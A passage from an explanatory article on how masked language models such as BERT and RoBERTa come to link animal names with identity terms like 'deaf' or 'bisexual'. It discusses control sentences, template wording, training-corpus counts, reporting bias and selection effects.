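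$$R = \frac{p(w \mid \text{horse, human}) \,/\, p(w \mid \text{horse, object})}{p(w \mid \text{teacher, human}) \,/\, p(w \mid \text{teacher, object})}$$

If $R$ is 1, switching to "she" and "who" changes the word's probability as much after "teacher" as after "horse". The table below gives invented probabilities of "deaf" for four imaginary models.

| What the model has learned | Horse, human | Horse, object | Teacher, human | Teacher, object | R |
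|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link between horses and deafness | 0.008 | 0.0002 | 0.008 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| A link in both frames | 0.008 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.00002 | 1 |
| A link only in the human frame | 0.008 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 | 10 |
| No link, but a teacher still counts as a person after "it" | 0.008 | 0.0002 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 10 |

The figures for "horse" are identical in every row. "Deaf" is 40 times as likely in the human sentence, and the published change rate would be the same for all four models. But in two of the models, "deaf" is ten times as likely for a horse as for a teacher in the same human sentence, while in the other two it is equally likely for both. A list based only on the "horse" sentences would not show this difference.

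$R$ alone isn't enough, because it misses the link in the second row and suggests one that doesn't exist in the last. The last case is a real risk with "teacher", because "It is a teacher which is ___" is bad English, and a model may still fill the blank as it would for a person, whatever the pronouns. Comparing "horse" with "teacher" within the human frame shows whether the noun matters. $R$ then shows whether the grammar matters more for one than the other.

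A single control noun would still be a weak test. "Teacher" has associations of its own, and "She is a chair who is ___" is an odd sentence. Several nouns of each kind would be better, ideally about as common as the animal names.

Even within one frame, a word can become more likely without having any link to the noun. Probabilities add up to 1, so if "horse" makes "married" and "divorced" less likely, "deaf" may become more likely just because their probabilities fell. Comparing "deaf" with a neutral adjective such as "old" for each noun controls for this. If both rise by the same factor, the increase isn't specific to "deaf".

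### How much depends on the wording

Even a well-controlled comparison may hold for only one way of phrasing the sentence. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded templates from earlier studies by hand, for example by changing the tense or swapping active for passive. A small group of specialists reviewed the new versions. The resulting changes in measured bias ranged from an 81% reduction to a 162% increase.

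Those two figures come from different tasks. The reduction occurred in a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where the gap between men and women was already tiny and went from −0.037 to 0.007. In a third task, rating sentences as positive or negative, 13 of the 40 rewordings changed the verdict on gender bias.

The 162% increase comes from the masked-model test, which used the smaller RoBERTa and Kurita and colleagues' score. The original template is "[person] is [trait]", with words such as "he" and "she" for the person. Seshadri and colleagues reported the percentage of traits that the model linked more strongly with men than with women.

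| Template | Positive traits leaning male | Negative traits leaning male |
|---|---|---|
| [person] is [trait] | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| [person] was [trait] | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| [person] can be described as [trait] | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Average of all four rewordings | 52.5% | 55.3% |

The other two rewordings, "tends to be" and "is prone to being", must have averaged about 69% for positive traits and 74% for negative ones. So this RoBERTa links bad traits with men or with women depending on whether the sentence says "is" or "was".

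Calling this a 162% increase in bias is misleading, though, because an even-handed model would score about 50%, and the move from 21.1% to an average of 55.3% brings the result closer to that. The spread between wordings is the more important finding. Some rewordings also change the meaning slightly. People usually say "prone to being" about something bad, for example. Seshadri and colleagues accept that their versions are not exact paraphrases, but "is" and "was" are close enough that such a large difference between their results is hard to defend.

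Kurita and colleagues used the same template and found that BERT linked 80.0% of positive traits and 78.9% of negative ones more strongly with men. RoBERTa's figures are nearly the reverse. Either the two models link most of these traits with opposite genders, or the two teams set up the calculation differently.

Later work on masked models gives a less gloomy picture. In *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025) combined the score of Kurita and colleagues with a statistical model that gives each template and each tested word its own baseline. They also gave more weight to more natural sentences, judging naturalness by hiding each word in turn and checking how well the masked model recovered it. On this measure, where lower is more natural, "She is a considerate person" scored 1.8 and "She is a concerned person" scored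 13.8, though both come from the same template.

When they reanalysed two earlier studies of gender bias in BERT, every result kept the same direction. In one, the gap between men and women for occupations with a balanced workforce was 0.41, compared with 0.40 originally. For occupations dominated by women, it shrank from −1.18 to −0.83. In the other study, which covered 104 nouns such as "chef" and "patient", the gap was statistically significant, but gender explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

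One weakness of the method is that its formula lets the baseline differ between templates but uses the same gender gap for all of them, whereas Seshadri and colleagues found that the gap also changes. A version for animal names should let the difference between animals and control nouns vary from template to template. The weighting would also help, because these models presumably assign a low probability to a sentence like "She is a horse who is deaf."

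Researchers who test chatbots now vary the wording more systematically. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) uses 54 versions of every prompt, combining three phrasings of each of three parts with two ways of ordering the parts. *BiAxisBias* (2026) asked eight chatbots to make a choice about each statement in a set, using five equivalent questions. The choice changed at least once in 17.1% of cases. Some of that was chance, since asking the identical question three times changed 6.3% of choices, compared with an average of 10.5% for three different wordings. The chatbots' ranking from least to most biased stayed mostly the same.

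*Seeing Is Locating* (2026) responded to the warning from Seshadri and colleagues by rewording its questions about places for two current commercial models. Neither model showed weaker bias specifically under the original wording. For one of them, GPT-6 Luna, the refusal rate changed most. On one question, it rose from 10% to 61% when the rating scale was reversed.

A masked model always returns probabilities for the blank, and they are the same every time it is given the same sentence, so any difference between the results for two sentences comes from their wording. That makes the animal test unusually easy to check. Its two human sentences differ only in "she" and "he", and both are in the present tense. "She was a horse who was ___" and "This horse, who is ___, is a she" would be obvious additions, but nobody appears to have published results for either.

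## What in the training text could pair animals with deafness, blindness or sexuality?

If part of the pattern survives better controls, the training text is the obvious place to look for its cause. Writers mention when someone is deaf but not when someone can hear. Phrases such as "hearing dog" join an animal to a disability. Several of the 45 animal names are also names of people or places, and novels and news articles have their own conventions. These explanations are hypotheses, because nobody appears to have counted how often the animal names and the identity terms occur together in the training text.

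How often two words occur together in the training text probably matters. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of left-to-right models with public training text. The models tended to prefer a stereotyped sentence more strongly when its key words occurred together more often in that text. This correlation remained after the researchers controlled for word frequency. It was absent before training and consistently significant from step 2,000 onwards. However, the stereotypes were about people, and neither family consists of masked models.

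### The training corpora

BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT learned from English Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books. Liu and colleagues added three larger collections for RoBERTa.

| Corpus | Size | Contents | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia and BookCorpus | 16 GB | Encyclopedia articles and self-published books | All four |
| CC-News | 76 GB | 63 million English news articles, collected from September 2016 to February 2019 | RoBERTa |
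| OpenWebText | 38 GB | Web pages that Reddit users shared in posts with at least three upvotes | RoBERTa |
| Stories | 31 GB | Story-like pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web | RoBERTa |

News makes up almost half of RoBERTa's text, and the text it shares with the other models only a tenth.

Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, examined a copy of BookCorpus. Its creators downloaded free books of more than 20,000 words from Smashwords, a site for self-published e-books. Only 7,185 of the 11,038 books are unique, and six appear five times each, which gives their sentences extra weight. Bandy and Vincent could not confirm that BERT's developers used exactly this version.

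Sentences like "She is a horse who is deaf" must be very rare in Wikipedia and BookCorpus. Takeshita and colleagues used a program that analyses grammar to find pronouns referring to animals, and it found "who" referring to one of the 45 animal names 6,648 times in Wikipedia and 2,988 times in BookCorpus. That is about 9,600 clauses in roughly 3 billion tokens, or an average of 214 per name. Only some of these clauses continue with "is" and an adjective, though the program probably missed some clauses. If BERT gives "deaf" a high probability in the horse sentence, it is probably generalizing from sentences about people.

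The training text also doesn't easily explain the differences between models. BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT learned from the same two sources, yet their lists have little in common. Takeshita and colleagues note that BERT links obscenities with far more animals than the other two do. They conclude that the words in the corpus are unlikely to be the cause, and suspect that the models exaggerate small differences in the text.

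That is a fair objection to any explanation by text alone, but it doesn't show that the text is irrelevant, because a list of only five words can change completely when the probabilities change a little. The same text can produce quite different results for a small group of words. Yahia and colleagues also compared ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. On one test, overall bias scores stayed within 4 percentage points of each other, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19 points.

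### Writers mention the unusual case

Most people can hear, so writers rarely mention it. "Deaf" is a marked term, a word for the case people mention, and "hearing" is its unmarked opposite. The resulting gap between what happens and what people write about is called reporting bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives an example from Gordon and Van Durme, who described the problem in 2013: news articles mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common.

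*The World of an Octopus* (2021) measured the effect by looking for colour words in Wikipedia and Google Books, the kind of text these models learned from. Writers mentioned a colour less often for objects that have one typical colour than for objects that come in several.

The best published figures for identity terms come from Kaneko and Bollegala, who counted words in a copy of Wikipedia and BookCorpus. The table shows some of their counts beside the number of animal lists that include each word, out of 180 for human sentences (45 names in four models).

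| Word | Occurrences in Wikipedia and BookCorpus | Animal lists |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 82,133 | 0 |
| healthy | 52,631 | 0 |
| homeless | 25,417 | 6 |
| lesbian | 23,238 | 9 |
| homosexual | 15,121 | 1 |
| bisexual | 8,500 | 12 |
| atheist | 8,082 | 11 |
| heterosexual | 6,406 | 0 |
| autistic | 3,343 | 1 |

"Gay", "lesbian", "homosexual" and "bisexual" together occur 20 times as often as "heterosexual", although most people are heterosexual. We would expect this from reporting bias, but the true gap is smaller because many writers say "straight". Kaneko and Bollegala left out words with several meanings, which may be why "straight" is missing from their table. "Deaf", "blind" and "transgender" are missing too, so we have no total counts for three of the most frequent identity terms in the animal lists.

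The counts also show that overall frequency can't explain the lists. "Bisexual" is only a third more common than "heterosexual", yet it appears in twelve lists and "heterosexual" in none. The difference may lie in where the words occur. Writers may put "bisexual" after "who is" when they describe someone, and use "heterosexual" mainly before nouns such as "couples". Searching for "who is bisexual" and "who is heterosexual" would settle this. (It would also be worth checking that "heterosexual" is a single token in each model, since otherwise it could never appear.)

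This explanation could account for the near-absence of unmarked words such as "hearing" and "sighted" from the lists, but it isn't specific to animals. If writers put "deaf" after "who is" more often than "hearing", the model should also favour "deaf" after "She is a teacher who is". The explanation therefore gives no reason for RoBERTa to list "deaf" for "horse" and not for "wolf".

This explanation also works better for some words than for others. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) points out that people write a lot about unusual events but almost never about impossible ones, which models correctly treat as improbable. A deaf horse is unusual, and an owner or vet might write about one. Hardly anyone writes about a transsexual horse, so that word must have come from sentences about people.

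Model size may matter too. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier studies repeatedly found that smaller models, including RoBERTa, amplify reporting bias. Its own tests on the typical colours of objects suggested that very large models can overcome some of that bias. If reporting bias explains why models link neutral nouns with identity terms, the link should weaken in much larger models, though results about colours may not carry over to disability and sexuality.

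### Phrases that join animals and disability

Some animals are connected with disability. Guide dogs lead blind people, and hearing dogs alert deaf people to sounds. Inherited deafness is common in white cats with blue eyes and in some dog breeds, such as Dalmatians. Disability words also appear in the name "mute swan" and the phrase "blind as a bat".

If these phrases shaped the lists, we should find the following words.

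| Phrase or fact | Expected result | Models that show it |
|---|---|---|
| Deafness in white cats | "deaf" for "cat" | RoBERTa |
| Hearing dogs, deafness in dogs | "deaf" for "dog" | RoBERTa |
| Guide dogs | "blind" for "dog" | None |
| Blind as a bat | "blind" for "bat" | None |
| Mute swan | "mute" for "swan" | BERT, which also lists it for 30 other animals |

Only the RoBERTa results give real support to the idea that the training text pairs animals with deafness. RoBERTa lists "deaf" for nine names, including "cat" and "dog", and a random choice of nine would include both about once in 27 tries. DistilBERT lists "deaf" for twelve names, including "beetle", "fly" and "moth" but not "cat" or "dog", and no common phrase links flies with deafness.

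The other words in RoBERTa's lists for "cat" and "dog" suggest a more specific source, animal shelter notices. The list for "cat" includes "foster" and "Blind", the list for "dog" includes "foster" and "Homeless", and "foster" appears for no other animal. A notice seeking a home for a cat usually calls it "she" or "he", may well use "who", and mentions deafness or blindness because a new owner needs to know. Such notices are far more likely to be in RoBERTa's web text than in Wikipedia or BookCorpus, which would explain why the other models lack these words for "cat" and "dog". This seems the most plausible case of a real connection in the text, and searching for "foster" near "deaf" and "cat" would test it. But it doesn't explain "lesbian" and "transsexual" in the list for "dog", or "Polish" in the list for "cat".

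The absence of these words is weaker evidence than it seems, because the change rate misses associations that are equally strong in both kinds of sentence. BERT may well have learned to associate bats with blindness even if "blind" isn't in its list for "bat". The change rate should detect the effect of shelter notices, because they describe the animal as a person and so should make "deaf" more likely mainly after "she" and "who".

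### Names, places and slang

Animal names such as "molly" and "persian" can also refer to people, so a description of a person would be an ordinary way to end the sentence. Place names could have a similar effect. If the model treats "newfoundland" as an island, "She is a newfoundland who is ___" makes no sense, so the noun helps little and the prediction depends mostly on "she" and "who". In neither case would the model have linked an animal with an identity.

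The lists for object sentences show that some models represent "newfoundland" and "bombay" as places. DistilBERT's list for "newfoundland" includes "populated", "inhabited" and "dotted", and ALBERT's list for "bombay" includes "skyline" and "redeveloped". ALBERT's list for "turkey" includes "sliced" and "crisp", so ALBERT represents the meat rather than the country, as BERT and RoBERTa do, yet all three models list an identity term for it.

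Capitalization may be part of the reason. Takeshita and colleagues print the names in lower case, and probably did so in the test sentences too. BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT distinguish capitals, so in their training text "turkey" would mostly mean the bird and "Turkey" the country. Writers almost always capitalize a name like "Newfoundland", so the lower-case form is rare. The tokenizer may split it into pieces such as "new", "found" and "land", which would give the model even less information about what the sentence describes.

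Slang is a weaker candidate. Gay men use "bear" for a large, hairy man, and BERT lists "bisexual" for "bear". But BERT also lists that word for seven other animals, and the other three models list no identity term for "bear". If slang were the source, "gay" would be the most likely word, but it appears in none of the lists.

Such second meanings can't be the whole explanation, because RoBERTa also produces identity terms for "dog" and "horse", which don't have them. But they probably contribute to the results for "molly", "persian" and "newfoundland". One could measure their contribution by swapping in animal names with fewer other meanings, such as "guppy" for "molly" and "pheasant" for "turkey". If the identity terms disappear with "guppy" but remain with "pheasant", second meanings matter for "molly" but not for "turkey".

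### Novels and news

BookCorpus has an unusual mix of genres. Bandy and Vincent found that 26% of its books were in the romance folder, 14% in fantasy, 7% in science fiction and 5% in a folder for vampires. Self-published authors also write a good deal of shapeshifter romance, in which a lover can turn into a wolf or a bear, but BookCorpus has no folder for it or for stories about talking animals, so the amount of either is unknown.

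When a novelist uses "she" and "who" for a fox, the fox is usually a character. That would explain the many words for characters in the lists, such as "heroine" and "narrator". Genre accounts for more entries than any other explanation, though most of those entries are not identity terms.

For identity terms, there is only weak evidence that the pairings come from shapeshifter romance in the training text. BERT lists "bisexual" for eight animal names. Five of them, "bear", "fox", "lion", "tiger" and "wolf", are the kinds of animals that heroes of the genre turn into, and the other three are "dog", "newfoundland" and "rabbit". But BERT's lists for large predators are similar in general, so the five names don't count as five separate pieces of evidence. DistilBERT, which learned from the same text and from BERT's own outputs, lists "bisexual" for "bombay", "molly" and "newfoundland" instead.

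The pronoun counts don't give the genre explanation much support either. If the novels treated animals as people much more often than Wikipedia does, "who", "whose" and "whom" should make up a much larger share of the relative pronouns that refer to animals in BookCorpus. For the 45 animals, that share was 34% in BookCorpus and 32% in Wikipedia. Some of the Wikipedia cases may be about people called Robin or Molly, which would hide part of the difference. Even so, talking animals don't seem to dominate the novels.

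News could matter only for RoBERTa, the only one of the models that learned from CC-News. The articles in CC-News date from years when American politicians were arguing about which toilets transgender people could use and whether they could serve in the military. RoBERTa's text probably contains many articles on the subject, though there is no published count. If these articles were the main cause, "transgender" should appear most often in RoBERTa's lists, but it appears for two animals there, compared with eight in DistilBERT's lists and four in ALBERT's.

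News is also an unlikely source for "transsexual", because by 2016 most newsrooms preferred "transgender". Older web pages or adult sites seem more likely. Only RoBERTa lists the word, but this may be because it is not a single token in the other models' vocabularies, which are public and quick to check.

RoBERTa's list for "penguin" includes "lesbian", "married" and "unmarried", which may be connected to the many newspaper stories about same-sex penguin couples in zoos. But the most famous of these couples were male, and the list doesn't include "gay".

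The most direct way to test a genre's effect is to train the same model with and without it. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 left-to-right models that differed only in their training data. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both of their tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions, so a source's effects are hard to predict. For the animal sentences, one could train a small BERT on Wikipedia and another on BookCorpus, with several random seeds each, and see which produces the identity terms.

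### How to count the pairs

The standard measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log\frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

A pointwise mutual information (PMI) of zero means that two words occur together as often as chance predicts. A positive value means more often, and a negative value less often. Church and Hanks introduced this use of PMI in 1990. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives two of their examples, in which "drink" has a high PMI with the object "coffee" and "answer" with "telephone".

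We can work out what chance would give for "horse" and "lesbian". Kaneko and Bollegala's corpus has about 3 billion tokens, and "lesbian" occurs 23,238 times, or about once in every 129,000 tokens. Takeshita and colleagues counted "horse" 194,363 times in Wikipedia. (The number for both sources together would be higher, but this will do for an example.) Suppose two words count as occurring together if they are no more than ten tokens apart. Each "horse" then has 20 neighbouring positions, which makes about 3.9 million positions in all. If "lesbian" were scattered at random, about 30 of those positions would contain it:

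$$\frac{194{,}363 \times 20 \times 23{,}238}{3{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 30$$

If a search found 30 cases, the PMI would be 0. With 120 cases it would be log 4, or about 1.4, and with 10 it would be log ⅓, or about −1.1.

The measure becomes unreliable for rarer words. In this corpus, "autistic" would appear near "molly" only 0.5 times by chance, so a single sentence containing both would give a positive PMI. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), which used PMI to find words that go with terms for gender, race and age, ignored pairs that occurred together fewer than three times. A larger corpus would also make the measure more reliable.

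A positive PMI for "horse" and "deaf" would not be enough to show a special link, because "deaf" may be just as strongly linked with "teacher". The control nouns therefore need the same count. The two words can also appear close together without "deaf" describing the horse, as in "A deaf man rode the horse", so a second count should include only cases where "who is deaf" follows the noun.

Several other choices affect the result:

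- **The size of the window.** *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) compared counts over whole documents with counts over the shorter sequences that a model processes in training. The whole-document counts were slightly too high. BERT and RoBERTa process at most 512 tokens at a time, so words further apart than that shouldn't count.
- **Words with several meanings.** *BeanCounter* (2024), which counted identity terms in business documents, dropped "straight", "bi" and "ace" because they usually meant something else. "Hearing" and "blind" have the same problem, as in "court hearing" and "window blind", and so do "seal", "fly" and "crane".
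- **Spelling.** Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, searched for variants of each term with different spacing and capitals, because their search tool treats them as different strings.

*Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) counted how often names of diseases appear near words for race and gender in RedPajama, an open recreation of the training text of Meta's first LLaMA model. The same count for animal names and identity terms would provide most of the missing evidence.

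*Speciesist bias in AI* (Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to answering this question for animals. It used word vectors from GloVe, an older method that derives them from which words occur near each other in a corpus. Farm animals were closer to words such as "ugly" and "hate", and dogs, cats and parrots were closer to "cute" and "love". The study didn't test any identity terms. Testing them would be quick, but similar vectors are only indirect evidence that two words occur together.

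### Which tools can do it

Wikipedia and BookCorpus together are small enough to process with a simple script on an ordinary computer, but getting the right text is harder. The creators of BookCorpus no longer distribute it, and its public replacement, BookCorpusOpen, has a different mix of genres, with 18% romance and no vampire category. Liu and colleagues noted that not all of the larger datasets used for such models can be made public, so a count for RoBERTa may have to use similar collections.

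Several free tools now exist for larger collections. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) introduced one that counts words and pairs of words within documents. The paper's analysis of demographic terms covered gender, religion and race, but not disability or sexuality. *Infini-gram* (2024) can count any phrase in RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens in less than 20 milliseconds on average. It also covers the Pile, a collection that includes BookCorpusOpen. Jia and colleagues used Infini-gram to count pairs of terms up to 1,000 tokens apart. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and Choi, 2025) made 46 terabytes of web text searchable through a website and a programming interface.

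All these tools look for exact words. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents one that also finds similar wording by letting words be replaced, added or left out, so a search for "horse who is deaf" could find "mare who was deaf". But the tool measures similarity with word vectors, and it gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of 0.62. It might return passages about blind horses as well as deaf ones, so someone would need to read the results before counting them.

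The last step is to compare the counts with the models' scores. Eight identity terms and 45 animal names make 360 pairs, and the control nouns would add more. For each pair, one can compare the PMI with the model's score for the word, corrected for the word's prior probability. If the training text explains the pattern, pairs with a high PMI should have high scores even after controlling for how common each word is, as Yahia and colleagues found for stereotypes.

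The pairs need to be compared one by one, because two methods can reach similar totals with very different answers. Jia and colleagues answered 719 multiple-choice questions about medical diagnoses using only counts of how often symptoms and diseases occurred together. The counts gave the right answer to 46.7% of the questions, and OLMo, a language model trained on the same text, got 44.1% right. But the counts and the model were both right on only 24.8%, when 20.6% would be expected if their successes were unrelated. Likewise, if a third of the animal names in a corpus occurred unusually often with "deaf", this would explain RoBERTa's lists only if the lists contained largely the same animals.

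## How does a model turn patterns in text into such a prediction?

Sentences like "She is a dog who is deaf" must be rare in the training text, so a model has to base its prediction on patterns in other sentences. The best evidence on how models do this comes from experiments that didn't involve animals or identity.

### What each word contributes

In "She is a dog who is ___", the last "is" makes an adjective or a noun likely. "She" and "who" raise the probability of words that describe people, and "she" especially raises that of words for women, such as "lesbian" and "princess". "Dog" raises the probability of words that often appeared near it in training. The full stop after the blank lowers the probability of words that need a continuation, such as "very", and nothing else in the sentence narrows the choice.

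If every word added its own part to the context vector, each would multiply the weight of "deaf" by some factor. Suppose "she" and "who" multiply the weight by 20 compared with "it" and "which", and "dog" multiplies it by 3 compared with an average noun. Together they would multiply it by 60, but the change rate would show only the factor of 20 because the noun's part cancels.

Words with similar stored vectors also get similar scores, because each word's score depends on how well its vector matches the context vector. This probably explains why related words appear together in the lists, such as "coach", "coaching" and "coaches" in BERT's list for "beetle", and "witches", "witch" and "wizard" in DistilBERT's list for "rat". For the same reason, RoBERTa's five identity terms for "horse" may be closer to one result than to five separate ones.

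### Why loose sentences bring out weak associations

A weak association between words can affect a prediction more easily when many different words would fit the blank. In "The dog wagged its ___", "tail" gets nearly all the probability, so a word weakly associated with "dog" has almost no chance of reaching the threshold for the lists. No word dominates in "She is a dog who is ___", so even a weak association can be enough to raise "deaf" above the threshold.

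Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, measured how a single word changes BERT's predictions. In psychology, priming means that people respond faster to a word such as "pilot" if they have just seen a related word, such as "airplane". Misra and colleagues put either a related or an unrelated word in front of a sentence, as in "airplane. I want to become a ___" and "table. I want to become a ___", and compared the probability BERT gave to "pilot". They took 2,112 sets of words from a study of priming in people and tried each set with eleven sentences, from very loose to very restrictive. They measured restrictiveness by the probability of BERT's top word for the blank, averaged over the two sizes of BERT.

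The related word helped most in the least restrictive sentence, "the last word of this sentence is ___", where the top word had a probability of about 2%. The effect shrank as the sentences became more restrictive.

Some of this decline is arithmetic. Quadrupling a word's odds raises a probability of 2% to 7.5%, but one of 89% only to 97%. In the restrictive sentences, the tested word was often the likely answer already, so its probability had little room to rise.

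However, arithmetic can't explain why a related word sometimes lowered the probability of the expected word. For "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast", the larger BERT gave "bacon" a probability of 78% when the unrelated word "meteorite" came before the sentence. When "pork" came before it instead, "bacon" dropped out of the top five, so its probability was at most 3%. Misra and colleagues call this effect "distraction", and it was more common in sentences that restricted the missing word more strongly.

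The effect also depends on how the two words are related. In the loosest sentence, synonyms, opposites and members of the same category had much larger effects than other pairs. "Dog" and "deaf" are closer to one of those other pairs, "stomach" and "ache", two words that form a phrase, so "dog" probably makes "deaf" only modestly more likely.

### A single word can mislead the model

Adding one word can also change a model's answer to a factual question. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) put a misleading word in front of questions that the larger BERT had answered correctly. It completed "Birds can ___" with "fly", but "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk". The table shows how many correct answers BERT lost in two of their question sets.

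| Misleading word | Example before "Munich is located in ___" | 7,034 general facts | 386 places of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Dinosaurs? | 22.1% | 11.7% |
| Right answer to a similar question | Somalia? | 48.3% | 44.7% |
| Wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly | Prussia? | 59.9% | 99.5% |
| The same, followed by 20 neutral sentences | Prussia? | 41.2% | 98.4% |

Kassner and Schütze suggest that BERT mainly matches the current text against similar sentences from its training. But the misleading word they added to their prompts was often a possible answer, and in many of their examples BERT repeated it. The results of Misra and colleagues are a closer parallel to "She is a dog who is ___", because they always tested a different word from the one they added, and "dog" is not a likely ending for that sentence.

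A model may also predict words that fit another meaning of the noun. In Takeshita and colleagues' lists for object sentences, ALBERT's words for "mouse" include "kernel" and "xml", which relate to computers. BERT's words for "seal" include "forged", "void" and "binding", which suit a seal on a document. "It is a mouse which is xml" makes no sense whatever "mouse" means, so the link between the words seems to matter more here than whether the sentence makes sense.

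For "persian", BERT and DistilBERT both give "periodic", "convex" and "bounded", which are mathematical terms. Perhaps the tokenizer splits the lower-case name into pieces, and the result resembles a word like "Gaussian". These examples are only suggestive, because the change rate can pick out words with tiny probabilities. Misra and colleagues' experiment can't settle the question either, because they replaced or discarded sentences in which the tested word had the wrong meaning.

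### Word frequency enters at the last step

The model's predictions also depend on how common each word is. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT makes much of its adjustment for word frequency through a constant vector in the prediction layer, after the other layers have combined the words of the sentence. The effect was about as strong in the larger version of BERT, which Takeshita and colleagues tested, as in the smaller one.

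This helps explain why rare words appear in the animal lists. The layers below the prediction layer can produce a context vector that fits "transsexual" and "tired" equally well, and ranking words by ratio cancels the later correction for rarity.

The separation may not hold in every model. In the smallest GPT-2, removing the constant vector raised the distance between the model's average predictions and real word frequencies from 0.14 to 0.83. In the two largest versions, the distance rose only to 0.17. Those models must adjust for frequency somewhere else, possibly in the part of the context vector that changes from sentence to sentence. The ratio would not fully cancel an adjustment there, so the same test on a larger model might produce fewer rare words.

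### How selection can create a correlation

"Dog" and "deaf" could often appear together in the training text even if deafness were no more common in dogs than in other animals. McMilin (2022), in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, explains how with an example about Wikipedia. A random person born in 1801 is about equally likely to be a man or a woman, but one with a Wikipedia page is more likely to be a man, because few women of that time had the resources to become well known. The difference is smaller for people born in 2001.

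Gender and year of birth are unrelated in the population but correlated in Wikipedia, because both affect who gets a page. Statisticians call a common effect of two causes a collider, and McMilin calls the resulting distortion selection collider bias. A model trained only on the selected text has no data showing that the correlation is missing from the population.

McMilin (2022), in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, tested the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa on sentences such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager" and "In Mali, ___ will be an adult". None of these sentences indicates the person's gender. The years ran from 1801 to 2011, and the countries were the bottom ten and top ten in the World Economic Forum's gender equality ranking. For each year or country, McMilin counted the gendered words among the model's top five predictions and averaged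 the results over 36 sentences. A third set of sentences used the names of Reddit forums, ordered by the share of women among their commenters.

The table gives the correlation between the position of a year, country or forum in its list and the probability of female or male words.

| Position in the list of | BERT, female | BERT, male | RoBERTa, female | RoBERTa, male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 0.83 | −0.12 | 0.76 | −0.29 |
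| Countries | 0.48 | −0.70 | 0.72 | −0.53 |
| Reddit forums | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.34 | −0.30 |

In both models, female words became more likely with later years and more equal countries. On a straight-line fit, their probability in BERT rose by about 7 percentage points from Afghanistan, at the bottom of the list, to Iceland, at the top. The probability of male words fell only slightly over the years, which fits the account less well. McMilin notes that both models predict more male and female pronouns after 2000.

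The Reddit forum names help test whether the training text causes the correlation. RoBERTa learned from web pages that Reddit users had shared, and BERT did not. If this account is right, only RoBERTa should show a correlation, and McMilin found this pattern. But the result could have other explanations, because RoBERTa also learned from far more text of other kinds, and many forum names, such as "nfl", are hardly neutral. McMilin asked for more robust tests and left the forums out of the next study.

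That next study added the smaller versions of both models and found no clear effect of size. It also tested sentences in which the context determines the pronoun's gender. Moving the date from the early 1900s to the 2010s changed the larger RoBERTa's probability of a female pronoun by 0.1 percentage points in "The doctor told the man that ___ would be at risk without the vaccination". The change was 16.4 points with "someone" in place of "the man". It was 14.0 points when the sentence kept "the man" but ended in "would be on vacation next week", so that the pronoun referred to the doctor.

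The date can still affect the prediction when a sentence states the gender. In *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, McMilin (2022) later tested simpler sentences, such as "The female engineer said that ___ would need more time to complete the project". The date changed the larger RoBERTa's prediction by more than half a percentage point in 61% of the sentences that stated the gender.

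### Does this account carry over to animals?

It could carry over to deafness, but only under one condition. The table below uses invented numbers for 10,000 dogs and 10,000 cows, where 1% of each are deaf.

| | Hearing dogs | Deaf dogs | Hearing cows | Deaf cows | Deaf share, dogs | Deaf share, cows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All animals | 9,900 | 100 | 9,900 | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| In the text, if deafness attracts writers only for dogs | 990 | 50 | 99 | 1 | 4.8% | 1% |
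| In the text, if deafness attracts writers equally for both | 990 | 50 | 99 | 5 | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Suppose writers cover hearing dogs ten times as often as hearing cows, and deaf dogs five times as often as hearing dogs. If they also cover deaf cows five times as often as hearing cows, deafness is overrepresented in the text but has no special link with dogs. The link appears only if deafness increases coverage of dogs by a larger factor than coverage of cows. That is plausible, since owners and shelters have reasons to describe a deaf dog and farmers have few reasons to describe a deaf cow.

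The account works much less well for sexuality and gender identity. McMilin's argument starts from two facts about a population, such as a person's gender and year of birth, that are unrelated until selection connects them. No horses are transsexual in the sense that some people are, so the argument has no such population to start from. The simpler explanation for those words, that "she" and "who" make words for people more likely, doesn't need one.

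McMilin's tests also don't establish how a correlation got into the text. They show that the models learned to connect years and countries with pronouns. Selection is a good explanation for why the text would contain such a connection, but the country results might partly reflect what writers say about women's lives in those places.

### Do the models exaggerate what is in the text?

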